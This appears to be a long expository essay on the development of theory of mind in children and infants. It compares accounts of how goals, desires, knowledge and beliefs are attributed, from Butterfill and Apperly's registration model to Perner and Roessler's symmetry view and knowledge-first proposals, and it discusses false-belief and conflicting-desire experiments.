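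Whether Lucky has a theory of mind depends on the definition. If a theory of mind requires metarepresentation, she doesn't have one, because the goals and registrations she attributes aren't representations. But then she can predict where Maxi will look without a theory of mind, just as she can predict the path of the circle, and the contrast between beliefs and goals disappears for searches like his. Others say an observer has a theory of mind if she attributes states that come between what happens to an agent and what the agent does, and that play some of the roles of mental states. By this definition, Butterfill and Apperly say, Lucky acquires a theory of mind only with the fourth principle. Tracking goals would still require less than tracking beliefs, even though registration is much simpler than belief.

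### Mistakes about identity

Registration can stand in for belief only in some cases. Suppose that Mitch believes that Charly is in Baltimore and that, unknown to him, Charly is the same person as Samantha. It does not follow that Mitch believes that Samantha is in Baltimore. Registration works differently because it is a relation to the person herself, however Mitch thinks of her:

- Mitch registers Charly in Baltimore.
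- Charly is Samantha.
- Therefore, Mitch registers Samantha in Baltimore.

This argument is valid, just as anyone standing to the left of Charly must be standing to the left of Samantha. Lucky would therefore be baffled if Mitch kept searching for Samantha elsewhere. For similar reasons, Lucky could not track beliefs that are not about any particular object, such as the belief that every box in the room contains something.

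Butterfill and Apperly propose testing infants with a puppet that looks like Charly from one side and Samantha from the other. An adult sees Charly come out from behind a screen and go back. The puppet then turns round behind the screen, where only the infant can see it. The adult next sees Samantha come out and leave the stage. Nothing is left behind the screen, but the adult has good reason to think that Charly is still there. An infant who understood the adult's mistake would not be surprised to see the adult reach behind the screen. Lucky would be surprised, because she would expect the adult to register the one puppet as having left.

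An earlier experiment by Rose Scott and Renée Baillargeon seemed to show that eighteen-month-olds can track mistakes about identity. It used two toy penguins, one of which came apart and could hide a key. When assembled, it looked just like the other, and infants expected an adult to confuse them. Butterfill and Apperly reply that the infants needed to consider only which kind of penguin the adult thought was in view, not which individual it was. But on their alternative, the infants assume that the adult works out from the penguin she can see that the other kind must be under a cover. Attributing this short chain of reasoning to her goes well beyond Lucky's four principles.

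Other evidence fits the predicted limit better. In their 2016 paper, Butterfill and Apperly cite studies in which three-year-olds' eye movements, and adults' responses in a task about what a speaker was referring to, reflected someone's false belief about whether an object existed but not about its identity. They acknowledge that there are few such studies. The children's results alone might be explained by questions about identity being harder, and Apperly and Butterfill note that children don't pass some related tasks until they are five or six. The adults' results are stronger evidence for the limit, because adults have no trouble understanding mistakes about identity when they stop to think about them.

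### How an observer identifies the goal

Lucky can't predict where Maxi will look unless she already knows that he is after the chocolate. Michael and Christensen (2016), in *Flexible Goal Attribution in Early Mindreading*, argue that this leaves a serious gap in the theory. The first principle explains what a goal is but not how to identify one, and the other three principles depend on it. The same movement can serve many goals. For example, someone reaching for a tap is probably turning it on if the water is off, but turning it off if the water is running. The way Maxi walks back into the kitchen doesn't show that the chocolate is his goal, so an observer going by his movements alone could conclude only that he was heading for whichever cupboard he approached.

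Michael and Christensen review experiments suggesting that infants use much more information than this. Five-month-olds who had watched a box approach a cone and ignore a cylinder expected it to approach the cone again. They did not expect this if the cone had been the only object there, although they had just as much reason to associate the box with the cone. Infants of about a year took a choice to show a preference only if the agent could see both objects. Ten-month-olds did not attribute a preference to an agent who believed, rightly or wrongly, that there was nothing else to choose.

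Infants also seem to connect preferences with particular people, since they had no expectations about what a different person would choose. When someone had picked a doll over a truck, twelve-month-olds expected her to pick a different doll over a different truck. Michael and Christensen conclude that infants treat goals, preferences and beliefs as interrelated. They doubt that a system designed to work without flexible memory and reasoning could do this.

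Butterfill and Apperly accept that they need an account of how observers identify goals, and their reply sketches one. When people watch an action, their motor systems represent its possible outcomes, much as they do when people plan their own actions. Each representation generates expectations about how the movement will continue and may weaken if those expectations are wrong, so the outcome that remains is usually the real goal. This process could be fast, and it requires no thoughts about minds. However, Csibra and Gergely point out that people can use their own motor planning to interpret only actions they could perform themselves. The process would not easily explain how infants attribute goals to circles and boxes.

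Butterfill and Apperly also define a simple kind of preference as a relation between an agent, a pair of outcomes and a probability. The probability rises each time the agent pursues the first outcome when she could have pursued the second. Once it is high enough, an observer expects her not to pursue the second outcome when both are available. An observer who saw an actor repeatedly reach for a ball instead of a teddy would therefore be surprised to see her reach for the teddy, as Woodward's infants were when the actor switched toys.

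This relation can explain several of the findings that Michael and Christensen cite. When a box has only a cone to approach, its behaviour reveals no preference because it has no alternative. Each preference belongs to one agent, so it gives no information about anybody else. Lucky's second principle also rules out acting on an object one has not encountered, so an object hidden from the agent was never a real alternative. The experiment with dolls and trucks is harder to explain, because infants had to group the outcomes by the kind of object involved, and the definition does not include a way to do this.

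Butterfill and Apperly could also reply that infants may identify goals flexibly even if they can track beliefs only by registration. They are open to this because children who reason well about desire, perception or pretence often fail very similar tasks about belief. This reply would save their account of belief tracking, but it would weaken the claim that understanding goals requires very little, because infants' success with goals might then depend on a rich understanding of why people act.

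### Mistaken searches as efficient actions

Zawidzki argues that infants could anticipate a mistaken search without attributing even belief-like states. He thinks they need only apply an enhanced version of the teleological stance to brief stretches of behaviour, identifying a goal and expecting the agent to pursue it by means that are rational given the information available to the agent. Given what Maxi has seen, going to the blue cupboard is an efficient way for him to get his chocolate. The infant need not suppose that any unobservable state of Maxi causes him to go there, whereas Lucky's fourth principle treats registration as such a cause.

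But Maxi's information, unlike a barrier, is not part of the visible scene. When he comes back, the infant has to remember what he saw and let it override what she knows about where the chocolate is. An infant who does this is doing most of what Lucky does with registration, and her looking time is unlikely to show whether she also thinks of the information as a cause inside Maxi. Csibra and Gergely, whose stance Zawidzki extends, instead interpret the infant experiments as evidence that infants attribute representational mental states from as early as seven months, although they are not sure that infants under a year old can use this ability to interpret goal-directed actions.

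## The view that desires demand the same understanding as beliefs

If infants can follow goals without attributing mental states, three-year-olds who correctly say what other people want may be doing much the same thing. The psychologist Josef Perner, who helped devise the false-belief test, and the philosopher Johannes Roessler think this is what three-year-olds do. Their account is the main version of the symmetry view. It holds that children cannot think of a desire as part of someone's point of view until they can think of a belief that way, at about age four.

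### Explaining actions by good reasons

Roessler and Perner (2015), in *Pro-social cognition*, compare three explanations of why a man is taking an umbrella:

- He is taking it in order to stay dry.
- He wants to stay dry and believes that an umbrella will keep him dry.
- Getting wet is unpleasant, and an umbrella is a good way to prevent it.

Psychologists often assume that saying a man took an umbrella "in order to stay dry" is a short way of explaining his action by what he wants and believes. Roessler and Perner think that young children understand the phrase by combining a fact about what is good or bad, that getting wet is unpleasant, with a fact about what umbrellas do, that they keep people dry. These facts give the man a reason to take an umbrella, and the child assumes that people often do what they have good reason to do, so she need not consider what he wants or thinks.

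In *The practical other*, Perner, Priewasser and Roessler (2018) call explaining actions by good reasons pure teleology. Unlike the teleological stance that Csibra and Gergely attribute to infants, it requires the outcome to be worth achieving. An infant who watches one circle jump over a barrier to reach another has to judge only whether the jump is efficient, whereas a child using pure teleology must also see something good about reaching the other circle.

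Someone interpreting an action must also consider what the agent is able to do. A hungry person has a reason to walk to the cafeteria, but she won't go if she has just had a knee operation, and her hunger then gives other people a reason to fetch food for her. Roessler and Perner use this last point to explain why toddlers are so helpful. Infants of fourteen to eighteen months will often pick up an object that an adult has dropped and is trying to reach. If they understand the adult's reaching by seeing that it would be good for him to have the object, they already have a reason to hand it over. However, a child who attributed a desire to the adult might help just as readily if she cared about him, so her helpfulness doesn't show how she understands his action.

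Children's mistakes about Maxi are better evidence. Three-year-olds who say he will look in the green cupboard answer promptly and confidently. This makes sense if they are working out what he has good reason to do, since going there is the way to get the chocolate. But Perner and colleagues also allow that young children can take into account whether an event happened within someone's field of view, so it is a little puzzling that they ignore Maxi's absence when the chocolate was moved.

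### Different tastes without different points of view

Pure teleology can explain much of the evidence that children understand desires early. In Repacholi and Gopnik's experiment, eighteen-month-olds gave an adult broccoli although they preferred crackers. Schünemann, Schidelko and colleagues (2022) point out in *Children understand subjective (undesirable) desires before they understand subjective (false) beliefs* that a child could do this by thinking that broccoli is good for adults and crackers are good for children, much as rotten meat is good for hyenas but not for humans. The child would then expect different people to choose different foods without attributing a subjective desire to anyone.

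Roessler and Perner distinguish between what is good *for* someone and what is good *according to* someone. Getting wet is pleasant for Millie, a frog, and unpleasant for a man with an umbrella. Millie and the man don't disagree, because it is true that rain suits one of them and not the other. A child can regard both facts as objective, just as she can accept that a shoe fits one person and is too small for another.

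The same reasoning explains why children expect Sam to stop searching when he finds his rabbit. Finding it is good for him, so he has no reason to keep looking, and he'll be happy because something good has happened. This reasoning also weakens the test suggested earlier, which asks about a girl who wants a snowman before any snow has fallen. A child could answer correctly by thinking that a snowman would be good for the girl.

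A child who reasons in this way may still have a limited theory of mind on Premack and Woodruff's broad definition. She has to notice that the adult enjoys broccoli, and Perner and colleagues accept that pure teleology can involve mental states, such as the unpleasant feeling of hunger that makes it good to eat. But she lacks the idea that a person can mistakenly think something is good.

### When goodness depends on a point of view

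Suppose Anna and Ben are racing and each wants to win. Anna's victory is also Ben's defeat, whereas Millie's getting wet and the man's getting wet are separate outcomes, so one can be good and the other bad. A child who explains what people do by what is worth bringing about would have to think that Anna's victory is worth both bringing about and preventing. To avoid the contradiction, the child has to think of it as good from Anna's point of view and bad from Ben's.

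Wicked desires pose a similar problem. If a boy wants to push another child off a swing for no reason, the outcome he is after is plainly bad, so someone who looks only for good reasons can't make sense of what he does. She must understand that it seems good to him. This is the parallel with false belief on which the symmetry view rests:

- The chocolate is in the blue cupboard according to Maxi, but not in fact.
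- It is good that the child falls off the swing according to the boy, but not in fact.

One objection is that the child could still think about what is good *for* each person. Winning is good for Anna and bad for Ben, and pushing people off swings may be fun for the boy. Roessler and Perner have a partial answer. They say that to care about people is to be disposed to move from thinking that something is good for them to thinking that it is simply good. A child who makes this move for both Anna and Ben will reach conflicting judgments. But she need not make it every time, and it is hard to see why a child who can say that rain is good for frogs couldn't say that winning is good for Anna. The argument therefore depends on a claim about how young children think, and we can't establish that claim by reflecting on the concept of desire.

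### Reasoning within someone else's perspective

Perner and colleagues do not think that four-year-olds abandon good reasons and start to explain actions by inner causes. They think that children learn to apply the same reasoning within another person's perspective, which they call teleology-in-perspective. In Maxi's case, it has three steps:

1. The child keeps a record of what Maxi has experienced. It shows the chocolate in the blue cupboard, because he did not see his mother move it.
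2. She reasons about what would follow if the record were accurate. If the chocolate were still in the blue cupboard, Maxi would have good reason to think so and to go there.
3. She attributes that conclusion to Maxi.

If this is how children do it, they should be able to work out someone's false belief only when they can answer the corresponding question about what would have happened. Perner and colleagues describe a test of this by Leahy, Rafetseder and Perner. A mother puts sweets on a high shelf, where her tall son can reach them but her small daughter cannot. Whichever child gets the sweets takes them to their own room. In one story, the girl comes for the sweets wearing her brother's jacket, and her mother mistakes her for him. Children in the study tended to answer correctly that the mother would think the sweets were in the boy's room.

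In the other story, the boy takes the sweets but stoops on the way back to his room, and his mother mistakes him for his sister. The mother knows that her daughter can't reach the shelf, so she should think that the sweets are still there, but the children tended to say that she would think they were in the girl's room. They made the same mistake when asked where the sweets would be if the girl had come instead of the boy. Perner and colleagues argue that children who imagined themselves in the mother's place would have used what she knows about her daughter and got the belief question right.

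The matching errors suggest that children answer both questions in the same way. But they might also arise because both questions require a child to remember how tall the girl is while thinking about something that did not happen. In any case, the experiment concerns beliefs, and Perner and colleagues say much less about how a child works out what another person values. A child can use a record of what Maxi has seen to tell where he thinks the chocolate is, but a similar record for the boy would not explain why he thinks it good to push someone off a swing.

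### What the symmetry view predicts

The two views make different predictions about children who are too young to pass the false-belief test:

| What the child has to understand | Asymmetry view | Symmetry view |
|---|---|---|
| Someone wants something harmless | Can succeed | Can succeed, by thinking about goals |
| Two people want outcomes that exclude each other | Can succeed | Should fail |
| Someone wants something plainly bad | Can succeed | Should fail |
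| Someone has a false belief | Should fail | Should fail |

Perner and Roessler apply their prediction about conflicting desires only to cases where fulfilling one person's desire has obvious bad consequences for the other, as in a competitive game.

Evidence that children master subjective desires and false beliefs at about the same age is not enough to support the symmetry view, because many abilities appear at around four. Schünemann and colleagues note that the view also implies that the two abilities are related, so children who are good at one should tend to be good at the other. The results so far conflict. Priewasser, Roessler and Perner found this link in a competitive game, whereas Schünemann and colleagues found that young children reasoned better about wicked desires than about false beliefs.

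If the symmetry view is right, researchers who compare early success with "desires" to later success with beliefs are comparing goals with beliefs. The gap would then show that goals are easier to understand than beliefs, which few people dispute. It would be no evidence that attributing a desire takes less of a theory of mind than attributing a belief.

### Commands and assertions

Van Cleave and Gauker, in *Linguistic Practice and False-belief Tasks*, offer an account on which desires are easier to attribute than beliefs, although conflicts between desires are still difficult. They doubt that people attribute beliefs and desires mainly to explain and predict behaviour. Suppose Sally's mother tells her that she and her brother Billy must put their toys away. Sally tells Billy, "Mom wants us to put away the toys." She is passing on a command and making clear whose it is. If their friend Markie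 says that a party starts at four, Sally may tell Billy, "Markie thinks the party starts at four o'clock." She is passing on an assertion without vouching for it.

Van Cleave and Gauker suggest that children learn to talk about desires first because commands are simpler than assertions. To pass on a command, Sally must know who has authority and whether the command still holds. To pass on Markie's assertion to Billy, she must understand how information helps people carry out a plan, and that Billy may trust Markie even if she doesn't. Their explanation depends on the second task requiring more advanced thinking, which is plausible, but they take it for granted.

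They explain why children find conflicting desires difficult by describing two ways of understanding conflicting commands. On what they call the infantile model, one command cancels the other. On the personalised model, both remain in force because each belongs to the person who issued it, and the child decides whom to obey. They apply this to a card game in which the child hopes the next card will be red and an opponent called Fat Cat hopes it will be blue. For a child with the infantile model, her own "Be red!" cancels Fat Cat's "Be blue!", so she has no desire left to attribute to him.

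Van Cleave and Gauker's account resembles Perner's idea that a child must assign each view to its owner. But they take no position on whether children can attribute conflicting desires before they can attribute false beliefs. They predict that practice in choosing between conflicting commands would help children understand conflicting desires, even without practice in talking about what people want. Their account fits less well with toddlers who hand broccoli to someone who prefers it before they have a word for wanting, and it is a stretch to treat a silent hope about a card as a command to the world.

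### Taking a perspective and confronting two

Moll, Ni and Stekeler-Weithofer (2022), in *Ontogenetic steps of understanding beliefs*, distinguish two ways of dealing with another person's perspective. When an adult searches for a toy in the wrong box, a toddler may help by fetching it from its new place. The toddler adjusts to what the adult has and hasn't seen, but need not realise that the adult is mistaken. Moll and colleagues call this practical perspective-taking, and caution that some experiments that seem to show it have not replicated well.

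At four or five, children also learn to confront perspectives, which means comparing someone's view of a situation with another view, or with how things are. They need this to answer the question about Maxi, because they have to judge what he thinks instead of helping someone in front of them. Moll and colleagues explain the change with a metaphor from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Toddlers can look through different pairs of glasses at different times, but they only later look at the glasses themselves and see how they affect the view.

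Moll and colleagues draw this distinction for beliefs and for what people see, but it also matters for the comparison with desires. When the experimenter holds out her hand for food, the toddler responds to a person who is present, whereas answering the question about Maxi requires a judgement about an absent character. Children may therefore pass the broccoli test before the false-belief test partly because it requires them to act rather than to judge. This can't be the whole explanation, since Wellman and Woolley used stories for both desires and beliefs and still found desires easier.

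Moll and colleagues, unlike Perner and Roessler, say that the possibility of error is inherent in beliefs and does not arise for desires. Perner and colleagues think people can be wrong about what is desirable, and give the example of someone who insists on three full meals a day against her doctor's orders.

### How much depends on the word "desire"

Part of this disagreement is about words. Roessler and Perner observe that when we say what people want, we often mean only the goals they are pursuing. Saying that a man wants to stay dry may then add nothing to saying that he is taking an umbrella in order to stay dry. Both sides can agree that young children understand wanting in this sense.

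Philosophers also use "desire" for the attitude of taking something to be good. A person can take something to be good when it isn't, so anyone who understands this attitude must understand that people can be mistaken. If desires are attitudes of this kind, the symmetry view is true almost by definition. But this account fits many desires poorly. For example, a dieter can want a slice of cake while thinking it would be bad to eat it.

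Defenders of the asymmetry view can instead define desire by its direction of fit, so that a desire can be unfulfilled but not mistaken. Someone who thinks that Anna and Ben both want to win then has to keep track of each child's desire and see that only one can be fulfilled, but she doesn't have to think that either child is wrong about anything. That may well be easier than understanding a false belief, even though it still requires attributing mental states to both children.

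Experiments can show whether young children understand anything more than objectively good outcomes, though not which of these states deserves the name "desire". If children who fail the false-belief test can reliably say that Anna and Ben want incompatible things, or that a boy wants something they themselves consider bad, then they understand more than pure teleology implies. If they can't, researchers still need to check that the difficulty is in understanding the desire. A three-year-old may know that her opponent wants to win but be reluctant to spoil the game for him.

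## The view that knowledge comes first and false belief is the hard case

The asymmetry and symmetry views both compare desire with belief. Several philosophers and psychologists now argue that this leaves out a more basic state, knowledge, because children, apes and adults work out what others know more readily than what others believe. If they are right, it is too simple to say that attributing epistemic states (states that concern how things are) requires a theory of mind while attributing desires does not, because knowledge is also an epistemic state and children seem to attribute it early.

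Philosophers have traditionally analysed knowledge as belief that is true, justified and perhaps something more. Someone following this analysis would work out what John believes about his keys and then check whether that belief was good enough to count as knowledge. Antilici notes in *Knowledge First* that the philosopher Timothy Williamson argued that if the concept of belief is part of the concept of knowledge, children should acquire the concept of belief first. Williamson thought they seemed to do the opposite.

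### What sets knowledge apart

Nagel (2017), in *Factive and non-factive mental state attribution*, argues that the important distinction is between factive states, such as knowing, and nonfactive states, such as believing. Many researchers instead contrast true beliefs with false ones, and treat knowledge as much the same as true belief. Nagel points out that this approach doesn't obviously account for two ordinary thoughts. An observer may think that a man believes there is cereal in a box, but not know whether he is right. Or she may think that he knows what is in the box, because he can see into it, although she doesn't know herself.

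A change in the world can also end someone's knowledge without changing their belief. When Maxi's mother moves the chocolate, he no longer knows where it is, but he keeps the same belief and will act on it in the same way. Nagel concludes that belief, whether true or false, is harder to attribute than knowledge. She also thinks that observers work out false beliefs from knowledge they have already attributed. For example, a child can tell that Maxi thinks the chocolate is in the blue cupboard because the child earlier took him to know it was there.

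Phillips, Buckwalter and colleagues, in *Knowledge before Belief*, list four features of knowledge:

- People can know only what is so.
- A true belief can fall short of knowledge. John thinks there is a house key in his jacket. The key he has in mind has fallen out, but he has forgotten that there is another in the other pocket. He is right by luck, so he doesn't know.
- An attributor can take someone to know what she doesn't know herself, such as where to buy an Italian newspaper.
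- Knowledge is not tied to one sense. People can gain it by looking, listening or reasoning.

Researchers can use these features to check whether a child or a monkey is attributing knowledge or something else, such as seeing or true belief.

### Evidence from monkeys, children and adults

According to Phillips and colleagues, apes and monkeys distinguish individuals who know where food is from those who do not, but the evidence that apes understand false beliefs is mixed, and there is no evidence that monkeys do. Children use the word "know" before "think". At about three, they can usually say whether someone knows what is in a closed container, but they don't usually pass false-belief tests until at least four. Young children also tend to treat "think" as if it meant "know", and deny that a person thinks something if it is false.

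One version of Maxi's story tests whether children are attributing knowledge or merely true belief. Maxi knows that his chocolate is in the red cupboard. While he is away, his sister takes it out and considers putting it in the green cupboard, but returns it to the red one. Maxi's belief is still true, yet children aged four to six often fail to predict that he will look in the red cupboard. Monkeys also fail to predict where a person will reach if food leaves a container and returns while the person cannot see it.

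These failures make sense if children and monkeys treat anyone who has missed something as ignorant. They are harder to explain if children and monkeys track registrations, because Maxi last encountered the chocolate in the red cupboard and so would still register it there. However, the story may simply confuse some children, who might wonder why it mentions the green cupboard.

Phillips, Knobe and colleagues (2018), in *Evidence for evaluations of knowledge prior to belief*, measured how quickly adults judge what others know and believe. If people had to identify a belief before they could attribute knowledge, they should be quicker to judge beliefs. Participants read short stories, including one about Mira, who points her telescope at Neptune. In one version, she follows her astronomy books and correctly identifies the bright dot as Neptune. In a second, she ignores the books and points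 the telescope at some dots that catch her eye. In a third, she misreads the books and expects to see Mercury. Participants then judged whether it was true that Mira "knows", or that she "thinks", she is looking at Neptune.

In two experiments that recruited 701 people, correct judgments took an average of 2,508 milliseconds for "knows" and 2,587 for "thinks". "Know that" is more common than "think that" in English, which might have explained the difference. But the reverse is true in French, and 150 French participants were also quicker with "knows", at 2,565 milliseconds against 2,730.

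The difference in English depended on the story. When Mira was right about Neptune, the difference disappeared once the experimenters controlled for how natural the sentences sounded, because it is odd to say that someone "thinks" what she plainly knows. When she expected Mercury, there was no reliable difference. The difference was clearest when she had no idea what she was looking at, and the correct answer to both questions was "false". A story can make it obvious that Mira doesn't know something without making it obvious whether she has formed a belief about it. The study is therefore better evidence that adults can recognise ignorance without first working out beliefs than that they attribute knowledge faster than belief.

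In another study that Phillips and colleagues cite, participants read about Kate, who has revised hard for a history exam but lacks confidence. She decides to "just guess" that Queen Elizabeth died in 1603, which is correct. Most participants agreed that Kate knew the date, but few agreed that she believed it. This result would be surprising if people had to attribute a belief before attributing knowledge, though "believes" may suggest a confidence that Kate doesn't have.

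### Knowing things and knowing facts

Sobel (2021), in *There's more to consider than knowledge and belief*, responds that belief seems to develop before knowledge in numerous cases. Wellman and Liu's scale appears to contain one, since Western preschoolers usually understand that people's beliefs can differ before they understand that someone can be ignorant of something. Much of the evidence that knowledge comes first compares it with false belief, which does come later on the scale, but Nagel's claim is about belief of any kind. Nagel could reply that the easier belief task doesn't test whether children understand belief. The experimenter tells the child where a character thinks something is, so the child can answer correctly just by choosing the place the experimenter mentioned.

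The psychologists Tomasello and Starmans question what kind of knowledge apes and infants attribute. A person can know a thing, such as a place or the smell of summer rain, whereas a belief is always a belief *that* something is so. An ape may understand only that a rival is acquainted with a piece of fruit, not that the rival knows the fruit is behind a rock. If so, the ape's success may show that relations to objects are easier to attribute than attitudes to facts, but leave open whether knowledge of a fact is any easier to attribute than a belief. Rakoczy and Proft (2022) similarly answer the question in their title, *Knowledge before belief ascription?*, with "yes and no", depending on the type of knowledge.

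Phillips and colleagues reply that attributors use the same ability in both cases. Attributors consider which parts of the world, as they understand it, another individual also understands. If apes attribute only knowledge of objects, that may be because apes can't think about abstract facts at all. Phillips and colleagues add that acquaintance can't explain how an ape that hasn't seen inside a box takes a rival to know whether it contains fruit, because the ape doesn't know of any fruit that the rival could be acquainted with.

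They also argue that knowledge is easier to attribute than belief, even when the knowledge clearly concerns a fact, because children can say that Sally doesn't know her marble is in the basket before they can say that she believes it is in the box. But this comparison has the same weakness as the story about Mira. A child can see that Sally doesn't know just by noticing that she missed something, but to attribute the false belief, the child also has to work out where Sally thinks the marble is.

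### One picture of the world or two

In *Why is knowledge faster than (true) belief?*, Westra accepts that people attribute knowledge faster and more automatically than belief, but objects that Phillips and colleagues don't explain why. In *Mindreading in Conversation*, Westra and Nagel offer an explanation based on how one person represents what another has in mind.

Suppose an observer sees a woman looking at a cat on a chair. The observer already knows that the cat is on the chair, and can attribute this knowledge to the woman just by linking her to that fact. Westra and Nagel call this a coupled representation. If a man's view of the chair is blocked, the observer can treat him as ignorant of the fact without considering where he thinks the cat is.

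To attribute a belief to the woman, the observer has to represent the cat's position twice, once in her own picture of the world and once in the woman's. The second representation is decoupled, which means the observer can keep it the same even if she sees the cat jump down. Westra and Nagel argue that this takes effort because the observer has to remember both pictures, suppress her own while using the other, and switch between them.

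Decoupling itself seems to be difficult, even when the two pictures agree. Westra and Nagel point out that five-year-olds have trouble even when an object leaves its box and returns to it while another person is away, although the child and that person then agree about where the object is.

Coupled representations are especially useful for learning from other people. Someone who asks a colleague when a meeting starts usually assumes the colleague knows, and accepts the answer as true. If she treated the answer only as something the colleague believed, she would still have to find out when the meeting was. Phillips and colleagues suggest that the ability to attribute knowledge evolved mainly for this kind of learning. An observer who doesn't know which of two boxes holds a ball can't predict where someone who does know will look, but she can tell whom to ask.

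An observer who relied only on this way of attributing knowledge couldn't distinguish someone who has no idea where the cat is from someone who wrongly thinks it is in the garden, or from someone who is right by luck.

Westra and Nagel say that attributing knowledge is not strictly metarepresentation, because researchers generally take metarepresentation to involve decoupling. If "theory of mind" referred only to metarepresentation, then we would be able to attribute knowledge without a theory of mind. On Premack and Woodruff's broader definition, we need a theory of mind to attribute knowledge, belief or desire. Neither definition makes a theory of mind necessary for attributing all epistemic states but unnecessary for attributing desires.

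### The objection from desire

Westra and Nagel leave desires and emotions outside the scope of their account. In 2025, deAlwis argued in *Factive Mentalizing and the Attribution of Desire* that desires nonetheless cause a problem for it:

1. If beliefs are hard to attribute because they require decoupling, other states that require decoupling should be hard to attribute too.
2. Attributing desires requires decoupling.
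3. So people should attribute desires slowly, with effort and late in development.
4. In fact, people attribute desires quickly, easily and early.
5. So decoupling does not explain why beliefs are hard to attribute.

deAlwis gives several reasons for the second step. Desires are nonfactive, since people want things that are not so, and an observer must therefore represent situations that are merely possible or still to come. She must also represent what is good for other people separately from what she values herself. Finally, people often want incompatible things, as when Saritha wants the Celtics to win and Chandra wants them to lose. For the fourth step, he cites evidence that adults rapidly infer desires from behaviour, along with the broccoli experiment and a study in which children who failed false-belief tests could attribute incompatible desires.

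The argument from different values is weak. Roessler and Perner's frog example shows that an observer can include in her own picture of the world the fact that rain is good for one creature and bad for another, without needing a second picture. Defenders of the symmetry view would also say that some of the evidence for the fourth step concerns only goals.

One could also reply that decoupling takes effort only when it produces a conflict. Maxi's belief about the chocolate conflicts with what the child knows, whereas a girl's wish for a snowman doesn't conflict with the fact that there isn't one. But Westra and Nagel can't easily accept this, because they argue that decoupling is demanding even when the two pictures agree.

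deAlwis considers whether young children might attribute something simpler than desire. They might attribute a factive state such as liking, and so link the experimenter to the broccoli in front of her. Or they might have the concept of a proto-desire, which Bartsch and Wellman describe as nonrepresentational. A child with this concept would expect Saritha's desire to be satisfied only when the Celtics actually win, not when Saritha believes they have won.

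He rejects both suggestions because children can tell what they like from what others like, which he thinks still requires decoupling. But decoupling doesn't seem necessary here. A child can include in a single picture that she likes crackers and the experimenter likes broccoli, just as she can include that she sees the cat and someone else doesn't.

His other, stronger objection is that neither suggestion explains how children attribute incompatible desires. Before the game, there is no victory for Saritha to like. A proto-desire might relate each fan to a possible result, but the child would still have to represent two results that cannot both happen. It is unclear whether the child could do this without decoupling.

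deAlwis's own explanation is that other people's knowledge and desires are obvious from what they do, while their beliefs take more work to infer. In *Desire, decoupling, and factive mentalizing*, deAlwis calls this the efficient recovery account. It fits well with Westra and Nagel's observation that people can tell what someone knows about her surroundings by following her line of sight. Desires are less obvious than this suggests, though. As Bennett argued, an action reveals what someone wants only if we assume something about what she thinks. An observer can usually ignore this because she and the agent agree about the relevant facts.

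The account also has trouble explaining the results from Wellman and Woolley's stories. The experimenter told the children what each character wanted or thought, so they did not have to infer either state from behaviour, yet they found the questions about desires easier.

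## Experiments on conflicting and wicked desires

deAlwis's argument relies on evidence that young children can attribute incompatible desires. The symmetry view denies that they can do this, or understand wicked desires, before they can attribute false beliefs. Psychologists have studied both kinds of desire since the 1980s, with conflicting results.

### One boat, two destinations

In an unpublished student project from 1991, L. Lichtermann told three- and four-year-olds about two characters who reach a fork in a river, where one wants to go left and the other right. In one version each has a boat, so both desires could be fulfilled, and in the other they share a boat, so their desires conflict as Anna's and Ben's do in the race. The river then carries them both to the same side.

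Lichtermann asked who was happy and then whether the other character was happy too. Children could usually say who was happy, but when the characters shared a boat, the children often said the disappointed one was happy as well. They did about as badly on this version as on a false-belief task, and their scores on the two were highly correlated.

Chris Moore and colleagues' 1995 card game with Fat Cat gave a similar result. The child and Fat Cat each needed pieces for a jigsaw, and the colour of the next card decided which box they could both take a piece from. At first they needed the same colour, but later different ones. *Three-Year-Olds' Understanding of Desire Reports Is Robust to Conflict* (Harrigan, Hacquard and Lidz, 2018) reports that only 7 of 20 three-year-olds could say both which colour Fat Cat wanted now and which colour they themselves had wanted before.

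In *"This way!", "No! That way!"*, Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello (2007) suspected that these tasks were difficult for other reasons. Children might have thought that Lichtermann's disappointed character enjoyed going along with the other one. Fat Cat never said what he wanted, so children had to work it out from his missing piece, the box that contained it and the card that would open the box.

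In their own version of the boat story, the researchers had the characters quarrel aloud. Susi said, "The boat should go to the tree," and Tom replied, "No! The boat should go to the house." After the wind had blown the boat to one of these places, the experimenter asked where each character had wanted it to go and whether each was now happy or sad. The 24 children, aged between three and three and a half, named both desires correctly more than 80% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. They got both emotions right about half the time. They did no worse when the characters shared a boat than when there were two boats, and almost all failed the false-belief stories.

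Rakoczy and his colleagues then tested 32 three-year-olds with a game more like Moore's. The child and a puppet called Rudi had a sticker book with room for one more sticker. Whether a marble rolled left or right determined which sticker went in. The child wanted an exciting sticker and Rudi asked for a boring one. Eighteen children correctly said which way they and Rudi each wanted the marble to roll, and 19 answered correctly when the disagreement was between two other characters. About eight would have been correct by guessing. These results are evidence against Moore's explanation that children struggle to set aside what they want themselves.

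Only ten of the 32 children passed the false-belief task, but this gap between understanding desires and beliefs is less certain than the one in the boat study. Twelve children needed to hear the false-belief story again before they could answer simple questions about what happened in it, and only one of them passed. Of the other 20 children, 13 answered the desire questions correctly and nine passed the false-belief task, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

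### The payoff argument

Defenders of the symmetry view had treated the shared boat as a good test, but they later argued that children could pass it by thinking about one character at a time, and that only competition requires them to consider both. *Do children understand desires before they understand beliefs?* (Proft, Hoss and colleagues, 2021) sets out this argument using payoffs of 1 for a player who gets something and 0 for a player who gets nothing. Player A's payoff comes first, so (1;0) means that A gets something and B does not.

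| Situation | Outcome | Payoff to A | Payoff to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared boat | Boat goes to the tree | 1 | 0 |
| Shared boat | Boat goes to the house | 0 | 1 |
| Competition | Only A moves ahead | 1 | 0 |
| Competition | Both players move ahead | 1 | 1 |

In the boat story, a child can tell that A prefers the tree and B prefers the house by looking at each character's payoffs separately. In the competition, A moves ahead either way, so A's payoffs alone don't explain why A prefers (1;0) to (1;1). A prefers it because it holds B back, which matters to A only because they both want to win. A child therefore can't understand what A wants without considering what B is trying to do.

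In *Competition as rational action*, Priewasser, Roessler and Perner (2013) tested 71 children aged three to five with a competitive game. Three children at a time threw dice to collect beads, and the first to fill a stand won. The experimenters told them they could take beads from a common supply or poach them from another player's stand. Either move gave the child one bead, but poaching also left the other player with one fewer. The payoffs to the child and the other player were therefore (1;0) for using the supply and (1;−1) for poaching.

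Perner and colleagues reported that children who passed the false-belief test poached two and a half times as often as those who failed it. Very few of those who failed showed any tendency to poach. According to a University of Warwick summary, the children who failed did not retaliate even when other players took their beads. The researchers thought this especially significant because they would expect children who understood why someone had poached from them to poach back at least occasionally.

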